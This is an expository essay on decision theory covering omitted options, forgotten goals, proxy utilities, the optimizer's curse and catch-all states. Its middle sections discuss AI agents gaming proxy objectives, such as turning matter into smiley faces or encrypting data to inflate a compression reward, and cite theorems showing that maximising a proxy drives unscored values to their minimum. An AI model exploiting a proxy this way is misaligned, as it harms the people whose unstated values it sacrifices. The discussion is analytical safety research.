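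Together, her choices give her equal chances of losing 70 or gaining 30. The opposite choices would have given her equal chances of losing 55 or gaining 45, which is 15 better in both cases. She did the arithmetic correctly in each model, but she started both from a wealth of 100 and left out the other decision.

Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that this can happen to almost anybody who evaluates decisions separately. The proof uses the risk premium, which is the difference between a gamble's average payoff and the certain amount a person values equally. If adding a fixed sum to every payoff of some gamble changes a person's risk premium, there is a pair of independent decisions in which she gives up more money on average for safety in one than safety would have cost her in the other. Reversing both choices would give her the same risk and more money. The woman above gave up 20 units of average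 wealth to avoid the first gamble but refused to give up 5 to avoid the second.

The exception is a person with constant absolute risk aversion, whose risk premium for a given gamble doesn't depend on her wealth. She can model independent decisions separately without losing anything. Savage had no general test for when a small world is safe to use, but constant absolute risk aversion is the exact condition for this kind of separation. The condition is demanding, since economists widely agree that it is not the best description of people's preferences.

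### Categories and the things outside them

Describing the same possibilities with different categories can also change what people choose. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, a game has a 75 per cent chance of ending at once with no prize. Players who reach the second stage receive either $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $45, but they must choose between the two before the game begins. Of 85 people, 74 per cent chose the $30. When the same possibilities are described without stages, the choice is between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45, and only 42 per cent of another group chose the $30. The first group seem to have ignored the state in which the game ends early, because it has the same outcome whatever they choose. An expected-utility maximiser could ignore it too, but she would make the same choice under both descriptions.

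Leaving out categories has a larger effect on judgements of probability. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams that engineers use to organise the ways a system can fail, using the example of a car that won't start. The full diagram had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two further groups saw diagrams with three of the six main branches removed. All participants read that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility, and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers as proportions.

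| Category | Full diagram (93 people) | First shortened diagram (29 people) | Second shortened diagram (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.264 | 0.432 | – |
| Starting system | 0.195 | – | 0.357 |
| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 | – |
| Ignition system | 0.144 | – | 0.343 |
| Engine | 0.076 | 0.116 | – |
| Mischief | 0.051 | – | 0.073 |
| All other problems | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.227 |

In the first shortened diagram, "all other problems" included faults in the starting and ignition systems as well as mischief. If people had allowed for this, they would have given it a probability of 0.078 + 0.195 + 0.144 + 0.051 = 0.468, but they gave it 0.140 and spread most of the missing probability over the three branches they could see. In the second shortened diagram, they should have given it 0.611 but gave it 0.227. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience did little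 better. The 16 who saw the first shortened diagram gave "all other problems" 0.215, but the answers of the 13 who saw the full diagram implied 0.441.

These results suggest that people will give too little probability to a catch-all, a single entry for everything not listed, even after a warning that the list is incomplete. Adding a catch-all may therefore not fully protect an analyst's model against forgotten states. Slovic and colleagues also report a second study in which people who saw a shortened diagram judged starting failures of any kind less likely. The omission therefore distorted their estimate of the total risk as well as how they divided it among causes.

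The 1978 experiments also showed that people gave a branch more importance when it was presented as two branches. In a 2005 paper on probability assessment in decision analysis, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen explain such effects by proposing that people start by dividing probability evenly among the categories they see, then adjust too little. Suppose a farmer would give drought a probability of 0.1 if he thought about it in isolation, but always stops halfway between an even share and that figure. If his categories are "drought" and "no drought", an even share is 0.5 and he will say 0.3. If he divides "no drought" into four kinds of weather, an even share is 0.2 and he will say 0.15.

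A pull towards equal shares cannot by itself explain the neglect of "all other problems". With four categories, an even share is 0.25, so the pull should have kept that category's estimate between 0.25 and 0.468 in the first shortened diagram, but the estimate was 0.140. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three other explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. Russo and Kolzow conclude that the first, which psychologists call biased availability, is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguous categories can add to the problem.

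Specialists can miss states for similar reasons when they design real systems. The designers of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama meant its five emergency core cooling systems to be independent, but the systems' control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. Slovic and colleagues list this among cases where experts were too confident about the ways a technology could fail. Such cases don't show how often the problem occurs, because nobody compiles the cases in which designers foresaw the failure.

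### Options that do not come to mind

To find out how many options people miss, a researcher needs a longer list to compare theirs with. Gettys built one by pooling many people's answers. He asked students at the University of Oklahoma to play student representatives on the campus parking committee and write down every action, good or bad, that might ease the parking shortage, with no time limit. His team grouped the answers into general ideas and variations on them, and had people rate how useful each would be, with the best idea scoring 100.

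The typical student listed 11.2 actions, of which two or three scored above 45, while the pooled list contained 25 such actions. About two thirds of the students suggested a multi-storey car park, which scored 77.5 and was getting publicity in the student newspaper. Only 7 per cent suggested the top-rated idea, improving the trolley and bus services. No other idea scored more than 60, so anyone who missed both could do no better than 60, however carefully they compared the ideas they had listed. A second problem, finding housing for a penniless Canadian friend who was not allowed to work in the United States, gave similar results.

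Gettys then tested whether the students had missed actions because they hadn't tried hard enough. One new group could earn up to a dollar for each action, depending on its quality, a second earned a flat 50 cents per action, and a third received no bonus. The group paid for quantity did somewhat better than the others, but students in all three still found only two or three of the good actions. They also didn't realise how much they had missed. The median student thought about three good ideas remained, when there were more than twenty. Gettys compares this to high blood pressure, which patients don't notice. He suggests that the same memory failure keeps people from finding more actions and from estimating how many are left. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987) later published this line of research as *An evaluation of human act generation performance*.

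The comparison is somewhat harsh, because it measures one person against the combined ideas of many, and the cut-off of 45 was arbitrary. But the best student came fairly close to the benchmark, which suggests that it was not impossibly high. The missed options matter because a parking committee can adopt several measures at once. For someone who could carry out only one action, missing the other 24 would not matter, but most students missed the best one too.

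Gabrielle Adams and colleagues reported in 2021 that people trying to improve something tend to overlook the option of removing part of it. In one experiment, participants had to strengthen a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single brick. They lost ten cents of their payment for every brick they added, and the cheapest solution was to remove the single brick and let the roof sit on the layer below. Only 41 per cent removed a brick, compared with 61 per cent when the instructions mentioned that removing bricks was free. In other experiments, people found such solutions more often when they had more attempts or fewer distractions. This fits better with the idea that subtraction had not occurred to them than with the idea that they thought it was against the rules.

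Managers can shorten the list further by asking only whether to adopt a particular proposal. Paul Nutt, a management researcher who studied several hundred decisions made in organisations, found that this was common and that such decisions failed more often than those in which managers compared several options. He judged success mainly by whether the organisation put the decision into practice and kept to it. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) cites a similar finding about goals from Nutt's 1998 study, in which firms often judged strategic options by too few criteria and using more criteria led to better decisions.

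Nutt observed these organisations rather than assigning them to different methods, so the short lists may not have caused the failures. Managers in a crisis, for example, may have time to consider only one proposal and may be more likely to fail whatever they do. A powerful executive who insists on a pet project could produce the same pattern. Whether a decision lasts is an imperfect measure of its quality, since an organisation may keep a bad policy for years. The experiments avoid these problems, though their participants were mostly students with little at stake.

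### Goals that people forget

Bond, Carlson and Keeney tested whether people overlook their own goals in decisions that matter to them. Business students first wrote down all the objectives relevant to such a decision. They then saw a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and marked which of these matched something they had already written. The ticked objectives without a match were those the students recognised as relevant but had failed to mention.

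The first two studies asked participants what had mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had already made. The third asked students what they wanted from a summer internship while they were looking for one. The students had a week to think about it, got a reminder halfway through, and were encouraged to consult other people.

| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Recognised only on the master list |
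|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, first study | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, second study | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Bond and colleagues say participants missed nearly half of their goals, but by these averages they missed slightly more than half in every study. Thinking about the internship for a week made no visible difference. Siebert and Keeney later found that people also list fewer than half of the options they have.

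Participants forgot objectives that they considered important. In the first study, 71 per cent had missed at least one of the five objectives they then ranked highest, and 10 per cent had missed the most important one. Participants might have given higher ranks to objectives they remembered writing down, so the second study left a week between the listing and the ranking. The figures rose to 79 and 35 per cent. In the internship study, participants rated importance from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to objectives they had listed and 6.8 to those they had only recognised. They gave an average of 2.9 to an invented objective that none of them had mentioned, mentoring other employees, so they were not giving high marks to anything that sounded sensible.

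Bond and colleagues also considered whether participants had been lazy at the first stage. If so, those who wrote the shortest lists should have recognised the most objectives later, but the first study showed no such relation. The researchers think they may have understated the problem, because participants matched their own objectives to the master list generously. One student, for instance, matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts.

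It is less clear how much the omissions would damage a decision. Bond and colleagues did not distinguish goals people value for their own sake from goals that serve other goals. A student who lists "a full-time job offer" but forgets "good networking contacts" may have left out nothing of value, if contacts matter to her only because they lead to job offers. Including both in a utility function could then count the same benefit twice. The studies also measured students' lists, not their choices, so they don't show how many students would have picked a different school or internship if they had seen the full list.

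### When the first idea is good enough

Research on skilled players suggests that short lists can work well. Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed handball players a video of an attack and stopped it when the player with the ball had to act. The players named the first option that occurred to them, then any others, and then chose the best. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015) review the results in *Option generation in decision making*. Earlier options tended to be better than later ones, so players who produced more options had worse options on average. They also made poorer and less consistent final choices. Gary Klein and colleagues likewise found that the quality of chess players' candidate moves tended to fall from the first to the last.

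A likely explanation is that experienced players recognise the situation and first remember something that has worked before. Learning to do this requires many similar situations and prompt feedback, which a conservationist facing her first infestation has not had. Even among players the evidence is mixed. Del Missier and colleagues cite a study by Ward and others that contradicts Johnson and Raab, and they read Klein's results as showing that experienced chess players also miss good moves.

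Del Missier and colleagues point out that researchers who favour short lists of options usually report the average quality of the options, while those who favour long lists report the quality of the best one. To examine both, Del Missier and colleagues gave 141 students six minutes each to list solutions to a city's parking shortage, a charity's loss of public funding and high energy use at home. Students who listed more options had a better best option but a lower average, so both sides can be right about what they measured.

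In the same study, students who thought of more unusual uses for everyday objects such as a brick, when asked for as many as possible, also listed more options. This held even after adjusting for their scores on tests of memory, reasoning and mental control. Listing options for an unfamiliar problem therefore seems to take some invention as well as memory.

The average value of the options on a list matters only to somebody who sometimes fails to identify the best one. Suppose the conservationist first thinks of the targeted chemical, worth 75 in the original table without the pest state. She could use it at once or keep thinking until she has also come up with the moth alone (68), the status quo (40) and the plan to spray only if the moth fails (84). The longer list has a better best option, but its average is only 66.75. If she finds the best option with probability *r* and otherwise picks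 one of the four at random, her choice is worth 84*r* + 66.75(1 − *r*) on average. This exceeds 75 when *r* is above about 0.48.

Del Missier and colleagues conclude that a few quick ideas may be enough when time is short or a reasonably good result will do. A longer list is more useful when the choice is important, the problem is unfamiliar or the aim is to find something original. The conservationist would probably do better with the longer list, because she has months to compare four methods of weed control and can ask an expert to check her figures. A handball player has about a second before a defender closes the gap, and may do better with the first pass that comes to mind.

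## Utility functions that leave out something valued

A conservationist can list every method of weed control and still choose badly if she leaves native plants out of her utility function. Experiments by Bond and colleagues suggest that people often leave out goals they consider important. How much the omission worsens her choice depends on how she combines the goals she remembers and on which options she compares.

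### Building a utility function from attributes

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard method in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The analyst lists the attributes, scores each outcome on every attribute from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and combines the scores. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

U = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*ᵢ is the score on attribute *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

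The utilities in the original cactus table fit this formula with two attributes, clearing the cactus and not wasting resources. Eradication scores 1 on both. A thriving cactus scores 0 on the first, and on the second it scores 1 if no resources were wasted and 0 if they were. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give totals of 1, 0.25 and 0, which are the old utilities of 100, 40 and 20 rescaled.

Suppose she also values native plants, and that her weights for the cactus, resources and native plants are really 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5. The first two keep their old ratio of three to one, but adding the third attribute reverses the order of these outcomes:

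| Outcome (no resources wasted) | Utility with two attributes | Utility with three attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Cactus eradicated, native plants destroyed | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cactus thriving, native plants intact | 0.25 | 0.625 |

She could have left out native plants at any stage. She may have forgotten to list them, or listed them and then dropped them because nobody could measure the damage. She could also have left them out when she set the weights. Analysts often ask how much it would be worth to move an attribute from its worst to its best level among the listed options. If none of those options affects native plants, that improvement is worth nothing, so she can leave them out without changing her choice. But the weights are right only for that list, and she would need new ones once somebody suggested the moth.

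A weighted sum also assumes that the attributes do not interact. For outcomes that are certain, the main condition is preferential independence, which means that her preference between two outcomes that differ only in some attributes must not depend on the level of the others. For example, the amount she would spend to clear another hectare of cactus must not depend on how many native plants survive. If this holds for every group of attributes, at least three attributes matter, and some technical conditions are met, an additive function can represent her ranking of outcomes that are certain.

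An additive utility function requires a stricter condition, additive independence, which means that the decision maker cares only about the chances for each attribute and not about which results occur together. An analyst can test this by offering her two coin tosses. In the first, heads clears the cactus and saves the native plants, and tails does neither. In the second, heads clears the cactus but loses the plants, and tails saves the plants but leaves the cactus. Each goal has a 50 per cent chance in both tosses, so she is indifferent between them if the condition holds. Someone who dreads failing at both goals would prefer the second toss, which violates the condition.

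A weaker condition, utility independence, requires only that her attitude to gambles on one attribute doesn't depend on the level of the other. With two attributes, her utility function then has an extra term:

U = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + (1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂)*u*₁*u*₂

If both weights are 0.7, achieving one goal is worth 0.7 and achieving both is worth 1. The first coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.7, whereas a simple weighted sum would give 0.5 for both. These tests apply only to the attributes on the list, so she could pass them for the cactus and resources without having thought of native plants.

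### When the list of options grows

A proxy utility is a utility function that depends on only some of the attributes that matter. Suppose the conservationist divides nine units of labour among clearing cactus (*x*), repairing fences (*y*) and tending native plants (*z*). Her true utility, which covers everything she values, is √*x* + √*y* + √*z*. Because of the square roots, each further unit of labour on a task adds less utility than the one before. Her proxy is √*x* + √*y*, which leaves out tending native plants.

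An even split gives the highest true utility, 3√3, or about 5.20. Maximising the proxy puts 4.5 units into each of the first two tasks and none into the third, for a true utility of 2√4.5, or about 4.24. The loss is much smaller if every option on her list reserves some labour for native plants.

| Smallest *z* on the list | Division that maximises the proxy (*x*, *y*, *z*) | Proxy utility | True utility | Loss |
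|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 3.25, 3.25, 2.5 | 3.61 | 5.19 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 0.95 |

If every option keeps *z* at 2.5 or more, she loses only about 0.01 by leaving native plants out of her utility function. She could use this proxy on such options for years and find nothing wrong with it. If somebody then adds options that neglect the native plants entirely, the proxy ranks the worst of these four divisions first. Adding options can never lower the value of the best one under her true utility function, but it can leave her worse off when she chooses by a proxy. A utility model that is adequate for a short list therefore has to be checked again when the list grows.

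Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, makes the same point about artificial agents in *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. A programmer gives an agent a goal, U, and the best way she can think of to achieve U also does well by her own values, V. But the agent considers more options than she did, including one that is better for U and far worse for V. For example, she might tell the agent to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy, when it could produce many more smiles by turning all available matter into tiny smiley faces.

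In a 2009 talk, for example, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing the data it receives. He expected this to lead to science and art, which find patterns in what people observe. Yudkowsky replied that the agent could build devices that encrypt simple streams of ones and zeros and later reveal the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and the agent could then compress it enormously.

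Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests several reasons why people overlook such options. They may search only for solutions they would like themselves, just as nobody trying to open a stuck jar considers dynamite. The entry addresses the objection that chess players can find moves they hope their opponent will miss by suggesting that taking another player's perspective may require a separate effort. People may also notice that making others happy produces smiles without asking whether anything else would produce more of them.

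These explanations rest on a few anecdotes. Gettys's experiments provide better evidence that people overlook options, but his students missed parking schemes that they would have welcomed. Yudkowsky is concerned with options that nobody would want. A person choosing for herself can reject these once she sees them, but they are dangerous when somebody else, or a machine, chooses for her using a proxy for her values.

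Forbidding the bad option after discovering it may not help much. If the conservationist rules out *z* = 0 but allows anything above it, maximising the proxy leads to a division with *z* just above zero. At *z* = 0.01 her true utility is 4.34, barely higher than before.

A proxy can be right about almost every option and still select the worst one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a railway junction with two switches and therefore four settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1 is wrong about only one setting, but maximising the proxy selects that setting. The number of settings doubles with each added switch, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

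### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) asked when maximising a proxy is bound to do harm. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's true utility rises with each of them. The proxy depends on only J of these attributes (J < L) and rises with each of those. Every attribute has a minimum, and raising any attribute uses some of a limited resource, so only some combinations are possible. A robot changes the world gradually, staying within these limits, until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

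Theorem 1 is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the process would not have finished. This is why *z* ends at zero in the labour example.

Reaching the minimum for an omitted attribute is not always bad, and true utility may rise before it falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Suppose the first two attributes start at 1 and the others at 7, for a total utility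 of 16. If the first pair rises together as the second pair falls, utility climbs to 20, when all four are at 5. It then drops to about 14.1 if diversity and well-being reach a minimum of zero.

Theorem 2 gives two conditions that together guarantee unlimited harm, meaning that maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to any chosen level or lower. The first is that, for any level of true utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least that level is compact, ignoring the attributes' minimums. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction breaks the constraint or pushes utility below the level. The second is that some unscored attribute has a low enough minimum. The first condition is also necessary, since without it the guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

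The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. For any level of true utility, compactness ensures that one of the states at or above that level has the highest proxy value among them. From that state, the robot can lower the unscored attribute a little further and raise a scored one, which increases the proxy value. The states with the highest proxy values must therefore lie below that level of true utility.

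Suppose two attributes, *x* and *y*, can sum to at most 10, and true utility is −2^(−*x*) − 2^(−*y*), where negative levels represent damage. An even split has a utility of about −0.06. Maximizing a proxy that scores only *x* pushes *y* to its minimum. True utility is then about −1 if that minimum is 0, about −32 if it is −5, and about −1,024 if it is −10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider remedies. One is to require the robot to keep every unscored attribute at its starting level, so that each gain in a suitable proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Another is for the person to keep changing the proxy. Suppose she starts with labour divided 4, 4 and 1, and in each round scores only the task where extra labour would help most and the one where it would help least. With *y* held at 4, the best split is 2.5, 4 and 2.5. With *z* then held at 2.5, the best split is 3.25, 3.25 and 2.5.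 Her true utility rises from 5.00 to 5.16 and then to 5.19, and further rounds approach the maximum of 5.20.

This works for someone who knows all her values but can state only a few of them at once. A conservationist who has forgotten native plants would not know to add them to the next proxy or to tell the robot to leave them alone. A robot might protect them anyway if it avoided changing anything, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard to do reliably.

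### Objections and later results

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth accepts the theorems but doubts that compactness explains why proxies fail. In his example, somebody values happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*) equally, neither can fall below zero, and 2^*x* + 2^*y* can be at most 20. Maximising a proxy that scores only happiness gives about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than starting with 3 units of each, but slightly better than starting with 2 units of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so on its own it doesn't show that maximising the proxy makes anything worse, because the minimum may limit how much beauty is lost.

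Neth also argues that compactness excludes too many cases, because it never holds when utility has a lower limit. He replaces *x* + *y* with an S-shaped function of *x* + *y* that stays between 0 and 1. The new function ranks every state as before, and maximising the proxy leads to the same poor result, but Theorem 2 no longer applies. The theorem also doesn't cover the labour example, because true utility there cannot fall below zero.

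The model also assumes that gaining more of one attribute always uses resources that could have gone to another. In practice, improving one thing people value sometimes improves another. For example, if prickly pear crowds out native plants, clearing it helps them recover, so a proxy that measures only how much cactus is left may work well for a long time. The theorems describe what happens once all such joint gains have run out.

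Scoring every attribute does not remove the problem if the weights are wrong. Suppose the conservationist's proxy is √*x* + √*y* + 0.5√*z*, which gives native plants half their true weight. She maximises it by dividing her labour 4, 4 and 1, for a true utility of 5.00. If the proxy gives the plants a tenth of their true weight, her true utility is 4.44, little better than the 4.24 she gets by omitting them.

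Cross and colleagues study proxies that include every attribute but trade them off differently from the true utility function. They assume that the set of possible outcomes is bounded. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. They prove that a proxy that rises with every attribute can drive true utility to η or below if and only if some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

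In the labour example, every division that uses all nine units is on the frontier. The worst puts all nine into one task and has a true utility of √9 = 3. Maximizing the proxy 2*x* + *y* + *z* produces this division, because a unit of labour always adds more to the proxy when spent on *x*. Although this proxy includes all three tasks, it does worse than the one that omitted native plants. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that harmful proxies exist, not that anyone is likely to end up with one.

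The opposite mistake is to use a proxy that rewards something with no value of its own, such as a state that matters only as a step towards a goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the goal brings a large reward but is followed by a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives the intermediate step even a twentieth of the goal's reward, an agent can score higher on average by staying at that step forever. Similarly, a student who values networking contacts in themselves might keep collecting them and never apply for a job.

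The damage a faulty proxy does also depends on how thoroughly somebody searches for its maximum. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed goal defined by outcomes would almost always cause a catastrophe, unless the designer had provided an impractical amount of information about what people value. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent with the right limits on its ability produces good results. A random policy is unlikely to find the rare options on which the proxy and true utility differ sharply, but a very capable maximiser will find them if they score highest on the proxy.

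### The optimizer's curse

Utilities can mislead even if they include every attribute, because people have to estimate them. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. This holds even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. An option may rank first partly because its estimate is too high, so the highest estimate tends to be an overestimate.

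Suppose all the options are worth zero, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85 with three options, 1.54 with ten, and 2.51 with a hundred. A longer list is more likely to contain a better option, but it also makes the highest estimate less trustworthy.

The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, because errors then have less effect on which option is chosen. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler put it at 0.54 when three options are spaced one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are spaced two apart. The chooser finds the best option 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 92 per cent in the second. Smith and Winkler had originally published disappointment figures of 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in their simulation.

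Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate using Bayes' rule before comparing the options. This requires a prior, a probability distribution for how good such options usually are. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the adjusted value is

*m* + α(*v* − *m*), where α = σ²ₜ / (σ²ₜ + σ²ₑ).

Here *v* is the estimate, *m* is the average value of such options, σₜ is the standard deviation of their true values and σₑ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. The less accurate the estimate, the closer the adjusted value is to the average. If the prior is right, the option with the highest adjusted value is worth that much on average, which removes the expected disappointment.

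Suppose the conservationist compares the chemical with an imported wasp that has never been tried on prickly pear. Weed-control methods have an average utility of 50. Her adjusted values depend on how much she thinks they vary:

| | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Adjusted value if methods vary little (σₜ = 15) | Adjusted value if methods vary widely (σₜ = 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 75 | 10 | 67.3 | 74.3 |
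| Wasp | 90 | 30 | 58.0 | 82.0 |

The unadjusted estimates favour the wasp. The adjustment reverses this if she believes methods vary little, but not if she believes they vary widely. If she knows only a few previous methods, she may have no good way to tell which belief is right, and a poor prior can make her choice worse. When all the options share the same average and their estimates are equally accurate, the adjustment lowers the winner's expected value without changing which option wins.

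Moving every proxy score the same fraction of the way towards the average would not help the conservationist whose proxy omits native plants. In the labour example, the highest scores are too high because they come from neglecting the plants, and this adjustment would still rank the worst division of labour first. She would need evidence about the omitted attribute, or a reason to distrust unusually high scores more than ordinary ones.

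The curse also affects researchers who use data to choose a policy and then measure its success. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science*. All but two evaluated their policies with a model estimated from the data, a method that tends to exaggerate the benefits. Bastani and colleagues then simulated assigning refugees to places where they might find work, in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment. The method still produced estimated gains of around 60 per cent. Published studies had reported improvements of 22 to 75 per cent. The simulation shows that gains of this size can appear when there are none, though it doesn't prove that the published gains were false. Splitting the data into separate samples did not solve the problem.

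When many similar decisions have already been made, their results can supply the prior. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) take this approach to online experiments at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. In such experiments, the estimated effects of the changes a company decides to launch tend to be exaggerated. Their method is designed to work better when the prior is wrong.

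### Inferring utilities from choices

An analyst can try to infer a person's weights from her choices instead of asking her to state them. This avoids relying on her memory of her goals, but it usually assumes that she noticed every option she didn't choose.

Suppose the moth would clear all the cactus but destroy half the native plants, while the chemical would clear 80 per cent of the cactus and leave the native plants unharmed. Neither method would waste resources. With the three weights given earlier, releasing the moth is worth 0.75, spraying is worth 0.925 and the status quo is worth 0.625. The conservationist has not noticed that the chemical is available, so she releases the moth.

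An analyst who thinks she rejected the chemical, when she had only overlooked it, will conclude that clearing a fifth of the cactus matters more to her than saving half the native plants. He will infer that she values saving all the plants less than 0.4 times as much as clearing all the cactus, when she values it about 1.33 times as much. If he uses his figure to advise her, he will recommend eradicating the cactus at the cost of every native plant, which she would consider worse than the status quo.

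Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay proposed a more careful way to draw such inferences in *Revealed Attention* (2012). In their model, a person chooses the best of the options she notices, which may be only some of those available. They assume that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices. If removing an option she didn't choose changes her choice, she must have noticed that option and preferred her original choice to it.

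Suppose she chooses the moth from a brochure that also offers the chemical and uprooting by hand, but chooses the chemical when the brochure leaves out uprooting. If she had noticed every option, these choices would be inconsistent. Under limited attention, they show that she noticed uprooting in the longer brochure and prefers the moth to it. They don't show whether she prefers the moth or the chemical, because she may have missed the chemical in the longer brochure or the moth in the shorter one.

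The analyst makes fewer mistakes this way but learns less, and he has to observe choices from several overlapping lists. If she never chooses the chemical and removing it never changes what she does choose, he learns nothing about how much she values it. The method also depends on its assumption about attention, which would fail if an option she overlooked took up space in the brochure and kept her from reading about another.

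Analysts can have a similar problem when they themselves cannot observe some of the choices. Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2026), in *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives*, consider a population in which each person picks her favourite available option. Researchers often know how many people choose certain options but not how many choose each of the others. For instance, a transport researcher may know how many people take the bus or the train, but not how many of the others walk and how many drive. Researchers commonly combine the unobserved options into a single "outside option", even when they know what those options are.

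Kono and colleagues show how combining options can hide inconsistent choices. Their example has four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and nobody records how often people choose *c* or *d*. When only *a* and *c* are available, two thirds choose *a*, so one third choose *c*. When *b* is also available, one third choose *a* and one sixth choose *b*, so half choose *c*. Adding an option has increased the share choosing *c*, which cannot happen if everybody is picking a fixed favourite. Once the researcher combines *c* and *d*, the choices look consistent. The combined data also make *a* and *b* look equally attractive, although *a* does better against *c* in the full data. Kono and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record which specific options were available each time, even if they can't observe how many people chose each one.

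## Representing possibilities and options not yet thought of

Somebody who suspects that her model leaves something out can include it without knowing what it is. The conservationist could add a column headed "something I have not thought of", give it a probability, and enter a utility for each option. This column is a catch-all that stands for everything the other columns omit.

Suppose the catch-all has probability *c*, and she scales down the probabilities of the two original columns in proportion. If releasing the moth has utility *u* in the new column and the status quo has utility *v*, releasing the moth is worth 68(1 − *c*) + *cu* and the status quo is worth 40(1 − *c*) + *cv*. Releasing the moth is still the better choice unless *v* exceeds *u* by more than 28(1 − *c*)/*c*. This threshold is 1,372 when *c* is 0.02, 252 when it is 0.1, and about 65 when it is 0.3. She may therefore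 ignore the catch-all if she expects the unknown to be equally good or bad under both options.

The probability of the catch-all is hard to set. In the experiments with diagrams of car faults, people set it too low even after a warning that the diagram was incomplete. Past experience is of some help. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base the probability on how often a person has overlooked possibilities before. If 5 of 50 earlier releases of insects had effects that nobody foresaw, 0.1 is a reasonable starting point.

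The utility of a possibility nobody has thought of is even harder to estimate. Suppose nine of the last ten surprises each lowered utility by 10 and the tenth lowered it by 3,000. The average loss is 309, but someone whose records missed the tenth case would estimate it at 10. The next surprise may also be unlike any of these ten.

Steele and Stefánsson point out that ordinary models contain vague entries too. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without specifying whether it would be a collision or a swooping magpie. She can still say she would rather be in a car if one happened. But the cyclist leaves out the details because she thinks they don't matter, while the conservationist cannot supply them and suspects they do matter.

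Steele and Stefánsson are sceptical of a catch-all that stands for every other way the world could be. They argue that to understand it, a person would have to grasp the set of all possibilities, including those she cannot conceive of. The philosopher Chloé de Canson disagrees, arguing that a rational person always assigns it some probability. Steele and Stefánsson instead use a narrower, "subjective" catch-all, which covers only what the person herself suspects she has missed. If she suspects nothing, they leave the catch-all out of their model of her reasoning.

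Adding a catch-all column for unforeseen possibilities to a decision table does not add the options missing from its rows. A catch-all row would not work either, because nobody could carry out "do something I have not thought of." The conservationist can only decide to look for more options. Joseph Halpern, Nan Rong and Ashutosh Saxena represent this kind of search as a separate "explore" action.

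### Adding a possibility and splitting an old one

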